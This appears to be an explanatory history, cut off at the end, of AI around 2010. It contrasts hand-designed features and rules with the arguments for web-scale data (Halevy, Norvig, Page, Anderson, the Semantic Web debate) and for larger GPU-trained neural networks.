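# Data and scale instead of hand-designed features: the expectation of around 2010 and the debate over whether AI needed new ideas

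## How AI systems were built around 2010

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that people do by seeing, reading or reasoning, such as naming the object in a photograph or translating a sentence. Around 2010, researchers disagreed about what the field was missing. Some expected simple learning methods already in use to do new things once they had data on the scale of the whole web. Others expected the same of neural networks, an older kind of learning program, if researchers could make them much larger. Many doubted both because they thought AI still lacked its basic concepts. Both expectations later contributed to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that general intelligence comes from simple networks and learning rules run at sufficient scale.

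In most working AI systems around 2010, people had made many decisions before any learning began.

### An image classifier, step by step

A program that has to decide whether a photograph shows a person, for example, receives the photograph as a grid of brightness values. These values are a poor guide on their own, because nearly all of them change when the person steps to the left or into the shade. So researchers first designed measurements that vary less with such changes. A *hand-engineered feature* is a measurement of the input, such as a count of edges in an image patch, that a person designed for a learning program to use.

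One popular recipe was the histogram of oriented gradients, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005. For a window of 64 by 128 pixels it goes like this:

1. At each pixel, the program computes how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction. A steep change usually marks an edge.
2. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and tallies the edge directions in each cell, using nine bins of 20 degrees. Steep changes count for more. A direction between two bin centres splits its vote, so an edge at 85 degrees gives a quarter to the bin centred on 70 and three quarters to the bin centred on 90.
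3. It groups the cells two by two into overlapping blocks and rescales the tallies within each block, so that a dim photograph and a bright one give similar numbers.
4. It writes all the tallies in a row. There are 105 blocks, each with four cells of nine tallies, so the window becomes a list of 3,780 numbers.

The program learned none of this. People settled on nine bins and eight-pixel cells by judgement and by trying alternatives.

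Learning starts with the list of numbers. The usual learner was a *support vector machine* (SVM), a method that finds a boundary between two classes of examples. Each training photograph is a list of features **x** with a label *y*, which is +1 if the photograph shows a person and −1 if it does not. Training finds one weight per feature (together, **w**) and an offset *b*, so that the score **w**·**x** + *b* is positive for people and negative for everything else. Many boundaries usually meet this condition, and the SVM uses the one with the widest empty gap on either side. It finds this boundary by making the length of **w** as small as possible while keeping *y*(**w**·**x** + *b*) at 1 or more for every example, which gives a gap 2/‖**w**‖ wide. The examples on the edge of the gap are the "support vectors", and they alone determine the boundary. Where the classes overlap, the method allows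 some examples on the wrong side, with a penalty for each.

A flat boundary cannot separate some classes. For example, if an example is positive when exactly one of two features is present, no straight line can divide the positives from the negatives. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert raised this objection to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1969, and Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, pointed out that it also applies to SVMs. Researchers could use curved boundaries, but much of the skill still lay in finding features that made the classes easy to separate.

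The best vision systems of 2010 and 2011 were more elaborate versions of this design. Russakovsky (2014), which reviews the early years of the ImageNet contest, calls them "multi-stage hand-tuned pipelines". Programs in the contest sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The 2010 winners, a team from the company NEC, fed an SVM with two kinds of hand-designed feature, one describing the edges around a point and the other describing local texture. Their program's five best guesses missed the right label for 28.2% of the images. A team from Xerox won in 2011 with a list of around half a million numbers for each image and a separate SVM boundary for each category. Data shaped some of the middle stages, such as the step that compressed the lists, but people had chosen the initial measurements.

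### A language program made of rules

Some language programs of the period had no learning stage of their own. One example is the system described in *Stanford's Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System at the CoNLL-2011 Shared Task* (Lee, Peirsman and colleagues, 2011), which was built to work out which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing.

Their program takes sentences that other software has already parsed and runs them through 13 stages in a fixed order. It first collects every noun phrase, name and possessive pronoun, then discards unlikely candidates such as percentages and the "it" of "it is possible that". Next it links phrases that match exactly, then looser matches, and finally pronouns, because they are the easiest to get wrong. People wrote the rules for each stage by hand. One rule links "Clinton" to "Clinton, whose term ends in January". Another stops the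 program from linking "Lebanon" to "southern Lebanon", and a third stops it from linking a pronoun to anything more than three sentences away.

To improve such a program, a person thinks of another rule. Lee and colleagues added rules for working out who is speaking in a quotation, and the score on their development texts rose by almost two points. They also tried rules that drew on WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, but these did not help, so the group left them out of its entry in a 2011 international contest. The rule-based program came first in both tracks, though its scores of 57.8 and 58.3 out of 100 were not high.

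### Weighted graphs

Researchers who hoped for more from data or from size had different methods in mind, most of which can be described using graphs. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points joined by links. *The evolution of graph learning* (Perozzi, 2025) gives the example of the web, where PageRank, the method behind Google Search, treats pages as points and hyperlinks as links. In a *weighted graph*, each link also has a number.

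Take three units, A, B and C. A link of weight 0.8 runs from A to C, and a link of weight −0.4 runs from B to C. Set A to 1 and B to 0.5. Unit C multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its link and adds up the results:

(0.8 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

That is already a very small neural network. A full *neural network* is a weighted graph of simple units arranged in layers, and training sets the weights on its links. Each unit usually applies a further rule to its weighted sum, such as replacing a negative total with zero, which lets several layers together draw boundaries that are not flat. Monmouth University's *Computer Algorithms II Lecture Notes* (2008) quote a 1996 tutorial in which Anil Jain and Jianchang Mao said that neural networks "can be viewed as weighted directed graphs".

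Training means finding good weights. The program predicts an answer, measures how wrong it was (the *loss*), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats this with the next example. If the right value for C was 1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Raising either weight would reduce it, and A's weight has twice the effect on C because A's value is twice as large. Changing the weights to 0.88 and −0.36 raises C to 0.70 and lowers the loss to 0.09.

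With many layers, it is harder to know which way to adjust a weight in the middle, because changing it affects every layer after it. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the last layer, using the chain rule of calculus to compute each layer's adjustments from those of the layer after it. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular, though they were not the first to think of it.

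Training also adjusts the middle layers, so units there can come to respond to useful patterns that nobody specified. Features that a program learns from data, instead of receiving them from a designer, are called a *learned representation*. Yann LeCun, who built neural networks for reading handwriting, has said that this ability to learn features drew him to neural networks. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) quote him contrasting the "whole lot of papers on what features you should extract" with a system that finds its own.

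An *n-gram model* is a language model built by counting how often short sequences of words occur. Its table of counts is also a weighted graph. Suppose three points in the graph are the words "strong", "tea" and "coffee". If "strong" occurs 40 times in a collection of text, 30 times before "tea" and 10 times before "coffee", the link from "strong" to "tea" has weight 0.75 and the link to "coffee" has weight 0.25. To predict the next word, the program looks up the links from the current word. In a model that uses the previous two words, each starting point stands for a pair, such as "cup of". The weights are calculated directly from the counts, without repeated guesses and corrections, and every point has a plain meaning because it stands for a particular word or sequence of words.

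The tables get big quickly. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig calculates that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a memory of two words needs 10¹⁵ probabilities. No collection of text contains every sequence, so researchers use "smoothing", which gives a small probability to sequences that do not appear in the text.

Norvig also tested a spelling rule that English-speaking children learn, "I before E except after C", by counting letter sequences in a trillion words of English text. He found that "ie" is almost four times as common as "ei", but "cie" (as in "science" and "society") is almost three times as common as "cei". "I before E" alone is right 79.3% of the time, and adding the exception lowers that to 75.3%.

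Three terms describe the size of such systems. A *parameter* is one adjustable number in a model, such as a link weight. The three-unit example has two parameters, while Understanding AI reports that LeCun's 1998 document-reading network had 60,000. A *token* is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which text data are counted. *Compute* is the total number of calculations used to train or run a model. The three-unit network needs two multiplications and one addition per run. Training takes far more calculations because the program repeats the forward calculation and the backward corrections for every example, often many times.

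### The statistical turn, and why it has no single date

Different parts of AI shifted from human design to data at different times, and they did not always give up the same thing. People only later described these changes as a single turn around 2010.

Language processing had turned to statistical methods long before 2010. Church and Liberman recall that the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, measured the change across about 12,500 papers. They used a program that groups words into topics by how often they appear together, then tracked each topic's share of the literature by year. The share for probabilistic models began to rise in 1988, while the share for research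 on meaning and understanding fell steeply from 1978 to 2001. Of the ten 1988 papers most typical of the new approach, six dealt with speech or came from researchers who had published on speech recognition, an engineering field that had used probability early. Norvig spent about 14 years trying to get language programs to work with logical rules before he switched to statistical methods, and he saw nobody switch the other way.

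Church, who helped lead this revolt, gives pragmatic reasons for it. Funding had collapsed in the late 1980s, and the field wanted reliable results. Text was also becoming plentiful. A million words had recently been considered a large collection, but by 1993 some research sites had hundreds of millions or even billions. So researchers took up easier problems, such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb, and used n-grams knowing their limits. An n-gram model cannot connect two words that are further apart than its window, but in Church's experience, attempts to handle the rare long connections caused more errors than they fixed.

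By 2000, language researchers had stopped writing most of their rules by hand, and many of those rules had been replaced by statistics fitted to data. But statistical programs for labelling and classifying text still mostly used features that people had thought up, as vision systems did. In the data of Hall and colleagues, "features" heads the list of typical words for this topic. Letting programs find their own features was a separate step, which most language researchers had not taken by 2010.

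Companies were even slower to move away from hand-written rules. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013), in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, looked at programs that pick out names of people, firms and other entities in text. Only six of 177 research papers from 2003 to 2012 relied on rules alone, compared with 45% of commercial products in 2013 and 67% of those from large vendors. All three researchers worked at IBM, which sold a rule-based product, but their explanation is believable. If a customer wants names without "Mr" or "Dr", an engineer can delete a few rules, whereas a learned model needs complete retraining. They add that machine learning also takes a lot of labour, including feature design.

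*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) gives a rougher count for AI as a whole, based on the words in every abstract in the AI section of a large public archive of papers. "Logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among the words that declined most, and "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that grew most. Through the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks competed with SVMs, Bayesian networks (graphs of probabilities) and evolutionary algorithms, and no method dominated until neural networks did after 2012. The archive starts only in 1993 and holds a fraction of each year's work, so the counts are better evidence for the order of events than for exact proportions. They fit the recollection of Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, who told Hao that anyone who had predicted in 2011 that neural networks would soon be front-page news would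 have sounded as if they were on drugs.

### What had just become available

The years around 2010 stand out because much more data had become available. The web provided more text than earlier researchers could have collected, and Google had released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of it. Photo-sharing sites and image search had made pictures similarly plentiful. In the early 2000s, by contrast, a standard test collection held 9,000 images, and Fei-Fei Li, then a doctoral student, checked them herself over a few months.

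Photographs need labels before a classifier can learn from them, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk offered a new supply of labour for adding them. On this marketplace, people all over the world do small online tasks for small payments. When Li set out to build ImageNet, with millions of labelled pictures, her group calculated that the work would take student helpers more than 18 years. With Mechanical Turk, it took two years, according to Understanding AI.

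Graphics processing units (GPUs) were developed for video games and do many small calculations at the same time. In 2006 Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, announced CUDA, a system that let programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics. Training a neural network suits GPUs very well because it splits easily into small parallel calculations, although Nvidia had not designed CUDA with neural networks in mind. Few people wanted CUDA at first, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009.

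## The case for simple methods and web-scale data

Google's machine-translation group had been enlarging its collection of English text tenfold at a time, and in August 2006 it released the word counts to other researchers. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, gave the total as 1,024,908,267,229 words from public web pages. The release filled six DVDs and listed how many times each of 13.6 million different words and 1.18 billion five-word sequences had appeared, along with counts for shorter sequences.

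*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a short 2009 article by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all of Google, became the best-known case for simple methods and web-scale data. It compares a trillion-word collection of web text with the Brown Corpus, a standard collection from the 1960s. The Brown Corpus has only a million words, but people had corrected it by hand and labelled each word's part of speech. Nobody had cleaned up the web text. Norvig notes in his chapter *Natural Language Corpus Data* that "fnuny", apparently a misspelling of "funny", appears in it 12,750 times, as often as "rebating". Halevy, Norvig and Pereira thought that the web collection's size more than made up for the errors.

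The title "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" comes from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on why short formulas such as *f* = *ma* explain so much of physics. Language has no such formulas. One grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. Halevy and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop hoping for an elegant theory of language and use data to capture its complexity instead.

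### Memorize first, generalize later

The argument begins with speech recognition and translation, the language tasks that programs handled best at the time. These are harder than sorting documents by subject, which requires only a few bits of information from each document, while a translation program has to deal with every sentence. But people translate and transcribe all the time for their own purposes, such as for the European Union's institutions or television captions, and this leaves behind huge numbers of inputs paired with the right outputs. Nobody outside research routinely labels parts of speech, so programs for that task depend on experts, who are slow and expensive and often disagree. The first advice was therefore to use data that already exist "in the wild" instead of waiting for labelled data.

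ImageNet doesn't fit this advice well, because Li's group paid people to label millions of photographs at around the same time. Gupta (2017), in a Google post titled *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, lists large labelled collections among the causes of progress in vision after 2012. Hull (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google*, complained that most scientists had no equivalent of Google's data. Researchers who wanted to mine the biomedical literature, for instance, could mostly get only the abstracts.

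Halevy and colleagues argued that a program with enough examples should memorize them. An n-gram model does this with word sequences. The translation programs of 2009 did it with phrase tables, which list possible translations for each phrase found in the examples. Older translation programs had relied on elaborate rules about grammar and meaning, but the newer ones added general rules only where they worked better than the stored phrases, as they did for dates and numbers.

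Halevy and colleagues wrote that simple models with a lot of data "invariably" beat more elaborate models with less. Hull objected that this was often true, but not always. The comparison also varies both the model and the amount of data, so it does not show how the elaborate model would do with the same data as the simple one. Mihai describes one test of this in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*. Google researchers had used a neural network to beat a simple program by Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher, at guessing where a photograph was taken, but they had also used more photographs. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked them to give a simple method the same number, and it did about as well as the network. He added that neural networks can do many other things.

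A common worry in statistics is that a program with enough freedom to memorize millions of phrases will mistake accidents for patterns. A cautious researcher might therefore throw out anything that occurs only a few times. Halevy and colleagues thought this was almost always a bad idea, because rare events on the web are frequent when taken together. Suppose 10,000 different phrases each make up one in every 100,000 phrases in a text. Losing any one of them hardly matters, but together they make up a tenth of the text, and a program that drops them all will do badly on that tenth.

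Google's own release did not follow this advice. Franz and Brants left out words that appeared fewer than 200 times and sequences that appeared fewer than 40 times, so researchers who worked from the DVDs did not have much of the rare material. Some errors still remained, such as "fnuny", which appeared well over 200 times.

### Can a billion examples be enough?

Halevy and colleagues argued that memorizing examples can work for many tasks, even though there is no limit to the number of grammatical English sentences and a two-megabyte photograph could take any of 256^2,000,000 forms. Their reason was that people care about only a finite number of distinctions. If one pixel in a photograph becomes slightly darker, for example, nobody notices. So for many tasks, they wrote, "a billion or so examples" come close to a closed set, meaning that almost anything new will be close enough to something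 already in the collection and the program needs no rules for generating new cases.

The numbers for text are less encouraging. *Using Google as language model* (2006) gives the same figure as Norvig's calculation, 10¹⁵ possible three-word sequences. A trillion words of text can contain at most a trillion of them, so at least 99.9% are missing. Most of those are nonsense that nobody will write, so this does not refute the claim. Matt Mahoney, who ran a benchmark for text compression, gave a more troubling estimate in the online discussion *Google Founder* (2007). Mahoney reckoned that with a gigabyte of text a program is unlikely to find exact matches for sequences longer than about three words, and that with 10 terabytes, 10,000 times as much, it can match about five. Most sentences are much longer than that, so a program that deals with whole sentences has to combine familiar pieces in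 new ways.

### Why more data could change what a program does

People usually expect more data to make a program more accurate at what it already does, and they are right about models with a fixed number of parameters. A straight line fitted to a million points is only slightly better placed than one fitted to a thousand, and if the true relationship is a curve, the line will still be wrong.

Halevy and colleagues recommended *non-parametric* models, which have no fixed size and can grow more detailed as the data grow. In the simplest of these, the nearest-neighbour method, the program answers a question by finding the stored example most like it and returning that example's answer.

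The quality of the answer depends on how close the nearest example is. With few examples, the best match is usually poor and the answer is useless, and improving the match from terrible to bad does not help. But once the difference is too small for people to care about, the answer is as good as a correct one. So as examples are added, the matches can improve steadily until the program suddenly does something useful that it could not do before, with no change to its code.

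This is why the claim that many tasks have "a threshold of sufficient data" is a prediction about behaviour and not only about error rates. The article's example was scene completion, which fills a hole in a photograph with part of another photograph. It worked poorly with thousands of photographs and quite well with millions. One such comparison cannot show how sharp the threshold is, or whether other tasks have one.

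The prediction depends on how many ways the data can vary. If *n* examples are spread evenly through a space of *d* dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*). Having a thousand times as many examples brings the nearest one about 32 times closer in two dimensions, but only 1.4 times closer in 20. A photograph has millions of brightness values, so if real photographs varied freely in all of them, no collection would ever be large enough. The method can work only if the photographs people take vary in far fewer ways, at least in the ways people care about. Halevy and colleagues asserted something like this from experience and did not try to measure it.

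A reader called Jeremy raised a related problem in the comments on The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a blog post about the article. There are millions of photographs of the Eiffel Tower but only a couple of most places, so Jeremy expected scene completion to fail nearly everywhere. Norvig replied that the program does not need a photograph of the same street, because it can borrow from other streets. This seems right for streets, but Jeremy's other example, music recommendation, is harder to answer. Jeremy cited a study by Oscar Celma of about 10,000 artists, in which half of the recommendations went to the top hundred or so and half to the next few hundred, leaving none for the remaining thousands. Norvig answered that people can find obscure music if they start from something specific, as Norvig had done with the songs from a film. Jeremy doubted that those songs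 were obscure enough.

### Words instead of learned clusters

Halevy and colleagues thought that the trillion-word collection might already hold everything a program needed for some jobs, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data", but they did not think that counting had solved language. They also argued that researchers did not have to choose between hand-written grammars and n-gram counts, because how a program represents knowledge, where it gets the knowledge and how it reasons with it are separate choices. Researchers were already mixing approaches. One system, for example, could answer which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis by finding on the web that kale is high in calcium and that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis, and combining the two facts. A program that only looked up stored sentences would need a page that made the whole connection.

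"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" recommended representing text by its words, because languages had developed words for the important concepts over thousands of years. The alternative was latent analysis, in which a program groups words that appear in similar contexts and describes a text by its groups. The paper argued that such clusters lose information and are hard to learn and check, because a cluster may not correspond to anything that people have a name for. If "tea" and "coffee" fall into one cluster, for example, a program that sees only the cluster cannot tell them apart. Counting words also takes time in proportion to the amount of text, and many computers can easily share the work.

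But a table of words has its own serious weakness. A program learns nothing about "strong coffee" from many examples of "strong tea", because the table doesn't record that the two drinks are alike. A program that compares only words also has little chance of matching ideas expressed in different vocabularies. In the discussion with Norvig, Jeremy complained that physicists and computer scientists often invent the same method under different names and that search engines cannot connect the two. Norvig came close to conceding the weakness when he agreed that such matching was "something we as a field currently can't do".

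This turned out to be the weakest part of the article. The neural networks that later succeeded use learned representations, most of which have no name in any language, and Gupta credits much of the progress in vision to better representations. But the advice to learn from unlabelled data held up well for language, where later models learn mostly from raw text. Halevy and colleagues recommended it because there is so much more unlabelled text than labelled text.

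### Larry Page and the size of the genome

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, expected something similar for a different reason. In a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2007, Page predicted that AI would need "a lot of computation" but few clever algorithms. According to the transcript in *Google Founder*, Page reasoned that human DNA is about 600 megabytes compressed, smaller than Linux or Windows, yet contains the whole program for a person, including the part that starts up the brain. Page therefore guessed that the brain's algorithms are probably not very complicated, and that intelligence probably depends more on the amount of computation.

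Page's figure of 600 megabytes is reasonable. Human DNA has about three billion letter pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits, so the total is 750 megabytes before compression. One reader of Battelle Media's *Larry Page on AI* (2007) thought Page's figure was probably too high, because much of the DNA seems to carry no useful information.

A short program can still be very hard to find. Einstein's *E* = *mc*² is only a few symbols long, but it was hard to discover. There are 2^4,800,000,000 possible files of 600 megabytes, and almost none of them describe a brain. James Bowery pointed out in *Google Founder* that writing the most compact description of human knowledge might take enormous computing resources and a lot of human analysis, even if using it afterwards took few resources. Mahoney, who mostly agreed with Page, added that no general procedure can compute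 the shortest description of a data set. Evolution took billions of years to arrive at human DNA. So Page could be right that the program is small, and AI could still lack its basic concepts, because those concepts might be short too.

A mind also depends on more than DNA. Another of Battelle's readers objected that a growing body needs many developmental cues that are not in the DNA, and that the DNA is not the program that runs in an adult's head. Bowery similarly argued that a child starts with genes, gets the knowledge of earlier generations through language, and adds to both from direct experience. Mahoney estimated that an average person encounters about a gigabyte of text. This is more than Page's figure for the genome, although the text would also shrink under compression. The estimate leaves out everything else the person sees and touches.

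These objections don't refute the whole argument. If 600 megabytes of DNA, together with a body and a childhood, can produce a brain that learns, then the learning procedure does not have to be enormous. Most of what an adult knows is not in the DNA. Page seems to have had a similar idea for Google, since the speech described the perfect search engine as an AI that could answer any question from everything on the web. But Page relied on computation, while Halevy and colleagues relied on stored examples, and in this respect the speech is closer to the case for larger neural networks.

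### "The End of Theory"

Chris Anderson, the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, drew a far more sweeping conclusion from Google's success. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) wrote that with big data "more isn't just more. More is different." Google ranks pages by their incoming links without knowing why one page is better than another, and it translates languages that it does not "know". Anderson argued that scientists could likewise let computers find patterns in huge collections of data and stop looking for models, because "correlation is enough". His main example was the biologist Craig Venter, who discovered thousands of new species of bacteria by sequencing DNA from the ocean and the air. Venter knew almost nothing about each species except that its DNA matched nothing in the database.

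But this example depends on a theory, because a strange piece of DNA is evidence of a new species only to somebody who already knows how DNA and species are related. Anderson also wrote that, "given equal corpus data", Google could translate Klingon into Farsi as easily as French into German. That condition is hard to meet, because few people have ever needed to translate Klingon into Farsi and there is no large collection of examples to learn from.

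Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008) called the *Wired* essay a new low point for the magazine. Carroll's *What Good is a Theory?* (2008) took an example from particle physics, where experiments can produce too much data to keep. The Large Hadron Collider would generate about 10 petabytes a second and store about 15 petabytes a year, so a "trigger" would have to select very quickly which events to save. Physicists therefore need some idea of what they are looking for before they have any data to search.

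Anderson also quoted Norvig as saying, "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*: "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him about the quotation before publication, and he had told them that his talk actually contained the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Norvig had meant that if a model is going to be wrong, a computer might as well learn one quickly from data, rather than a person working one out slowly. When Norvig later asked about the essay, Anderson said, "I was going for a reaction."

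Norvig's account shows that a program that learns from data still contains a lot of theory. A spelling corrector built from word counts assumes that each word depends on the few before it, that word frequencies stay the same over time and that small typing errors are more common than large ones. Even using 513 heads in 1,000 tosses to predict that a coin will land heads about half the time assumes that the future will resemble the past. But Norvig thought Anderson was exactly right that "more is different". More data make new kinds of models possible, including some too complicated for anyone to write down or fully understand.

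### The dispute with the Semantic Web

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, had a different plan for making its contents useful to computers. In the Semantic Web, people would publish data in standard formats so that programs would not need to understand ordinary language. If every hotel described its dates and prices in the same way, one booking program could handle them all. The formats depend on *ontologies*, which are agreed lists of concepts and the relations between them. The result is a graph whose links have labels such as "is located in", rather than the numbers used in a weighted graph.

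Norvig publicly challenged Berners-Lee about the Semantic Web at an AI conference in July 2006. Lombardi (2006), in *Google exec challenges Berners-Lee*, reports three objections. Norvig said that millions of people who run websites cannot even write correct HTML, the code for ordinary web pages, that market leaders have no reason to share their data in a standard form, and that some people would lie in the data, as they already did to get higher search rankings. Montfort (2006), who was in the audience, recalls in *Google's Norvig Questions Berners-Lee on the Semantic Web* that Berners-Lee said nobody would have to write the data by hand, because simple scripts could convert existing databases. Berners-Lee also said that companies would share their data once a competitor did, as booksellers had done with their prices and stock levels. Lombardi reports his reply on deception, which was that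 the Semantic Web would record who had published each piece of information and why it could be trusted.

Andrew McCallum, who used probabilities to extract meaning from ordinary text, then asked why the Semantic Web could not express uncertainty. Doing so would have meant putting numbers on the links. Berners-Lee thought people would find it too hard to agree on the numbers. Montfort was not convinced, because people already share ratings of films and of the condition of used books.

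In their 2009 article, Halevy and colleagues repeated Norvig's objections and added one about cost. Encoding the knowledge in a chemistry textbook had cost one project $10,000 per page, and at that price a trillion web pages would cost ten quadrillion dollars. They also argued that standard formats don't solve the hardest problem, which is working out what the data refers to. A column with the official label "Company Name" can contain "HP", which means Hewlett-Packard in one table and Helmerich & Payne in another, and "Joe's Pizza" could be any of hundreds of restaurants.

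"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" proposed learning meanings from tables that people had already put on the web. Researchers had taken 2.5 million different sets of column headings from 150 million tables. If two headings almost never appear together but always appear with the same other headings, they probably mean the same thing, as "Company" and "Company Name" do. This is a clever use of messy data, but the reasoning is very close to that which groups "tea" with "coffee" in latent analysis, a method the article advised against for ordinary text.

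Supporters of structured data took the article as an attack. In a post quoted by The Noisy Channel, Stefano Mazzocchi accused it of setting two approaches against each other, and pointed out that Google depended on structure that people had added for machines, the links between pages. Norvig denied being against structured data, but said that noisy data from hundreds of millions of people are usually a better bet than perfect data from a few researchers. Hull defended careful annotation as expensive but worthwhile, citing shared models of metabolism in biology.

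Google soon used both. About two months after the article, Hausenblas, a Semantic Web researcher, celebrated Google's support for one of the Semantic Web's formats. In May 2012, Google (2012) announced the Knowledge Graph, a collection of more than 500 million people, places and other things and the relations between them. "Good news for all of us in the semantic web community," wrote Joshi (2012), who wondered why the announcement never used the word "semantic". *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a history of the movement, finds that the original vision of software agents reasoning over the whole web remains largely an aspiration, while knowledge graphs have spread widely. Google had started from large collections such as Wikipedia and the database Freebase instead of waiting for every website to label its own pages. That fits both Norvig's doubts about website owners and Berners-Lee's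 reply that the data could come from existing databases.

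## The case for larger neural networks

Larry Page expected AI to need a lot of computation and few clever algorithms. Some neural-network researchers thought, more specifically, that the networks of the 1980s had been sound but far too small, and that researchers had lacked the examples and fast computers needed to train them. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto had believed in neural networks for decades. LeCun, Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever, Andrew Ng at Stanford and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland also argued for larger networks or built them.

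Supporters of neural networks could point to one commercial success. In the mid-1990s, banks began to process checks with LeCun's networks, which at one point read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz that Understanding AI quotes. But neural networks did poorly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on to SVMs and other methods. It was possible that neural networks were only good for small problems such as reading digits, or that nobody had yet built one big enough for anything else.

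### Why deep networks seemed not to work

There was also a technical reason to doubt networks with many layers. Backpropagation works backwards through the network, multiplying each correction at every layer by a link's weight and by the slope of the unit's rule. Many networks used the S-shaped rule 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), whose slope is never more than 1/4. Where the weights are near 1, a correction therefore shrinks at least fourfold per layer. Less than a thousandth of it remains after five layers and less than a millionth after ten, so the early layers hardly learn.

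Researchers knew two ways around this. LeCun's *convolutional* networks used the same small set of weights across the whole image, which left far fewer weights to train. More recently, Hinton and others had trained deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data before training them on the actual task. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such additions were necessary, or whether plain deep networks only needed more training time.

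A neural network, unlike a table of words, works out its own features. It can therefore form similar internal descriptions of different inputs, such as "tea" and "coffee" or two photographs of the same dog.

An n-gram table grows automatically as text is added, but a designer fixes the number of parameters in a neural network before training starts. If that number is too small, more data will hardly help, so the network has to grow along with the data. Each example requires calculations for every parameter, so doubling both the parameters and the examples takes about four times the compute.

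### Ng's group and the graphics card

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, thought that existing neural networks might improve a great deal with more parameters or more data. Their argument was only an analogy with spelling correction and language modelling, where simple models had beaten newer and more complex ones because they could learn from far more data. But they had one hint that size could change what a model does. In sparse coding, a related method that builds each image from a few learned pieces, some units in large models stopped responding when a line got too long, which did not happen in small models.

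Training time was the obstacle to larger networks. Raina and colleagues listed four recent networks of the type they were using, which had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. They wanted a network with 100 million, which would have taken several weeks to train on an ordinary processor.

A GPU can do the arithmetic much faster, but moving numbers on and off it wastes most of the gain. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds including the transfers, and only 0.5% of that was spent on arithmetic. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters on the GPU and sent the training images over in large batches. For a layer with about 0.6 million weights, training was 13 times faster than on a two-core processor. For one with 45 million weights, it was 73 times faster, and training on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of about 35 hours. A four-layer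 network with 96 million parameters took around a day to train.

These experiments measured speed and did not show whether the larger networks would be better at recognizing things. Hinton's group got encouraging results that same year using Nvidia's CUDA to train a network for speech recognition. Hinton told a conference that a thousand researchers should buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused.

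### Plain backpropagation on handwritten digits

Cireşan's group, which included Schmidhuber, put the simplest version of the idea to the test. The researchers used no convolution and no layer-by-layer training, only ordinary backpropagation on a GPU that ran it about 40 times faster. The task was MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained five networks:

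| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 digits wrong out of 10,000, and its second guess was right for 30 of those. The previous record was 39 wrong, from a more complicated method. A difference of four digits could easily be luck, since a count of 35 errors would vary by about six from one test set to another. But the result was enough to show that a big, plain network could match more complicated methods. An earlier plain network, with a single hidden layer of 800 units, had made twice as many errors.

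Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected methods that combined both to prevail. The next year the same group reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*).

The paper's table shows that performance depended on more than the number of weights, since the nine-layer network did worse than a four-layer network with fewer weights. A large network would also have been little use with only 60,000 examples. Before every pass through the training set, the program rotated, stretched and warped all the digits, so the network rarely received the same image twice. The method still relied on human knowledge of handwriting, but people used it to design these changes to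 the training data instead of to design features. The warping imitated small uncontrolled movements of the hand, and the program rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because 1s and 7s look alike.

### A billion connections and a cat

GPUs of the time usually had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, which limited the size of a network. Google could instead spread a network over many ordinary machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls this "scaling out", as opposed to "scaling up" with GPUs.

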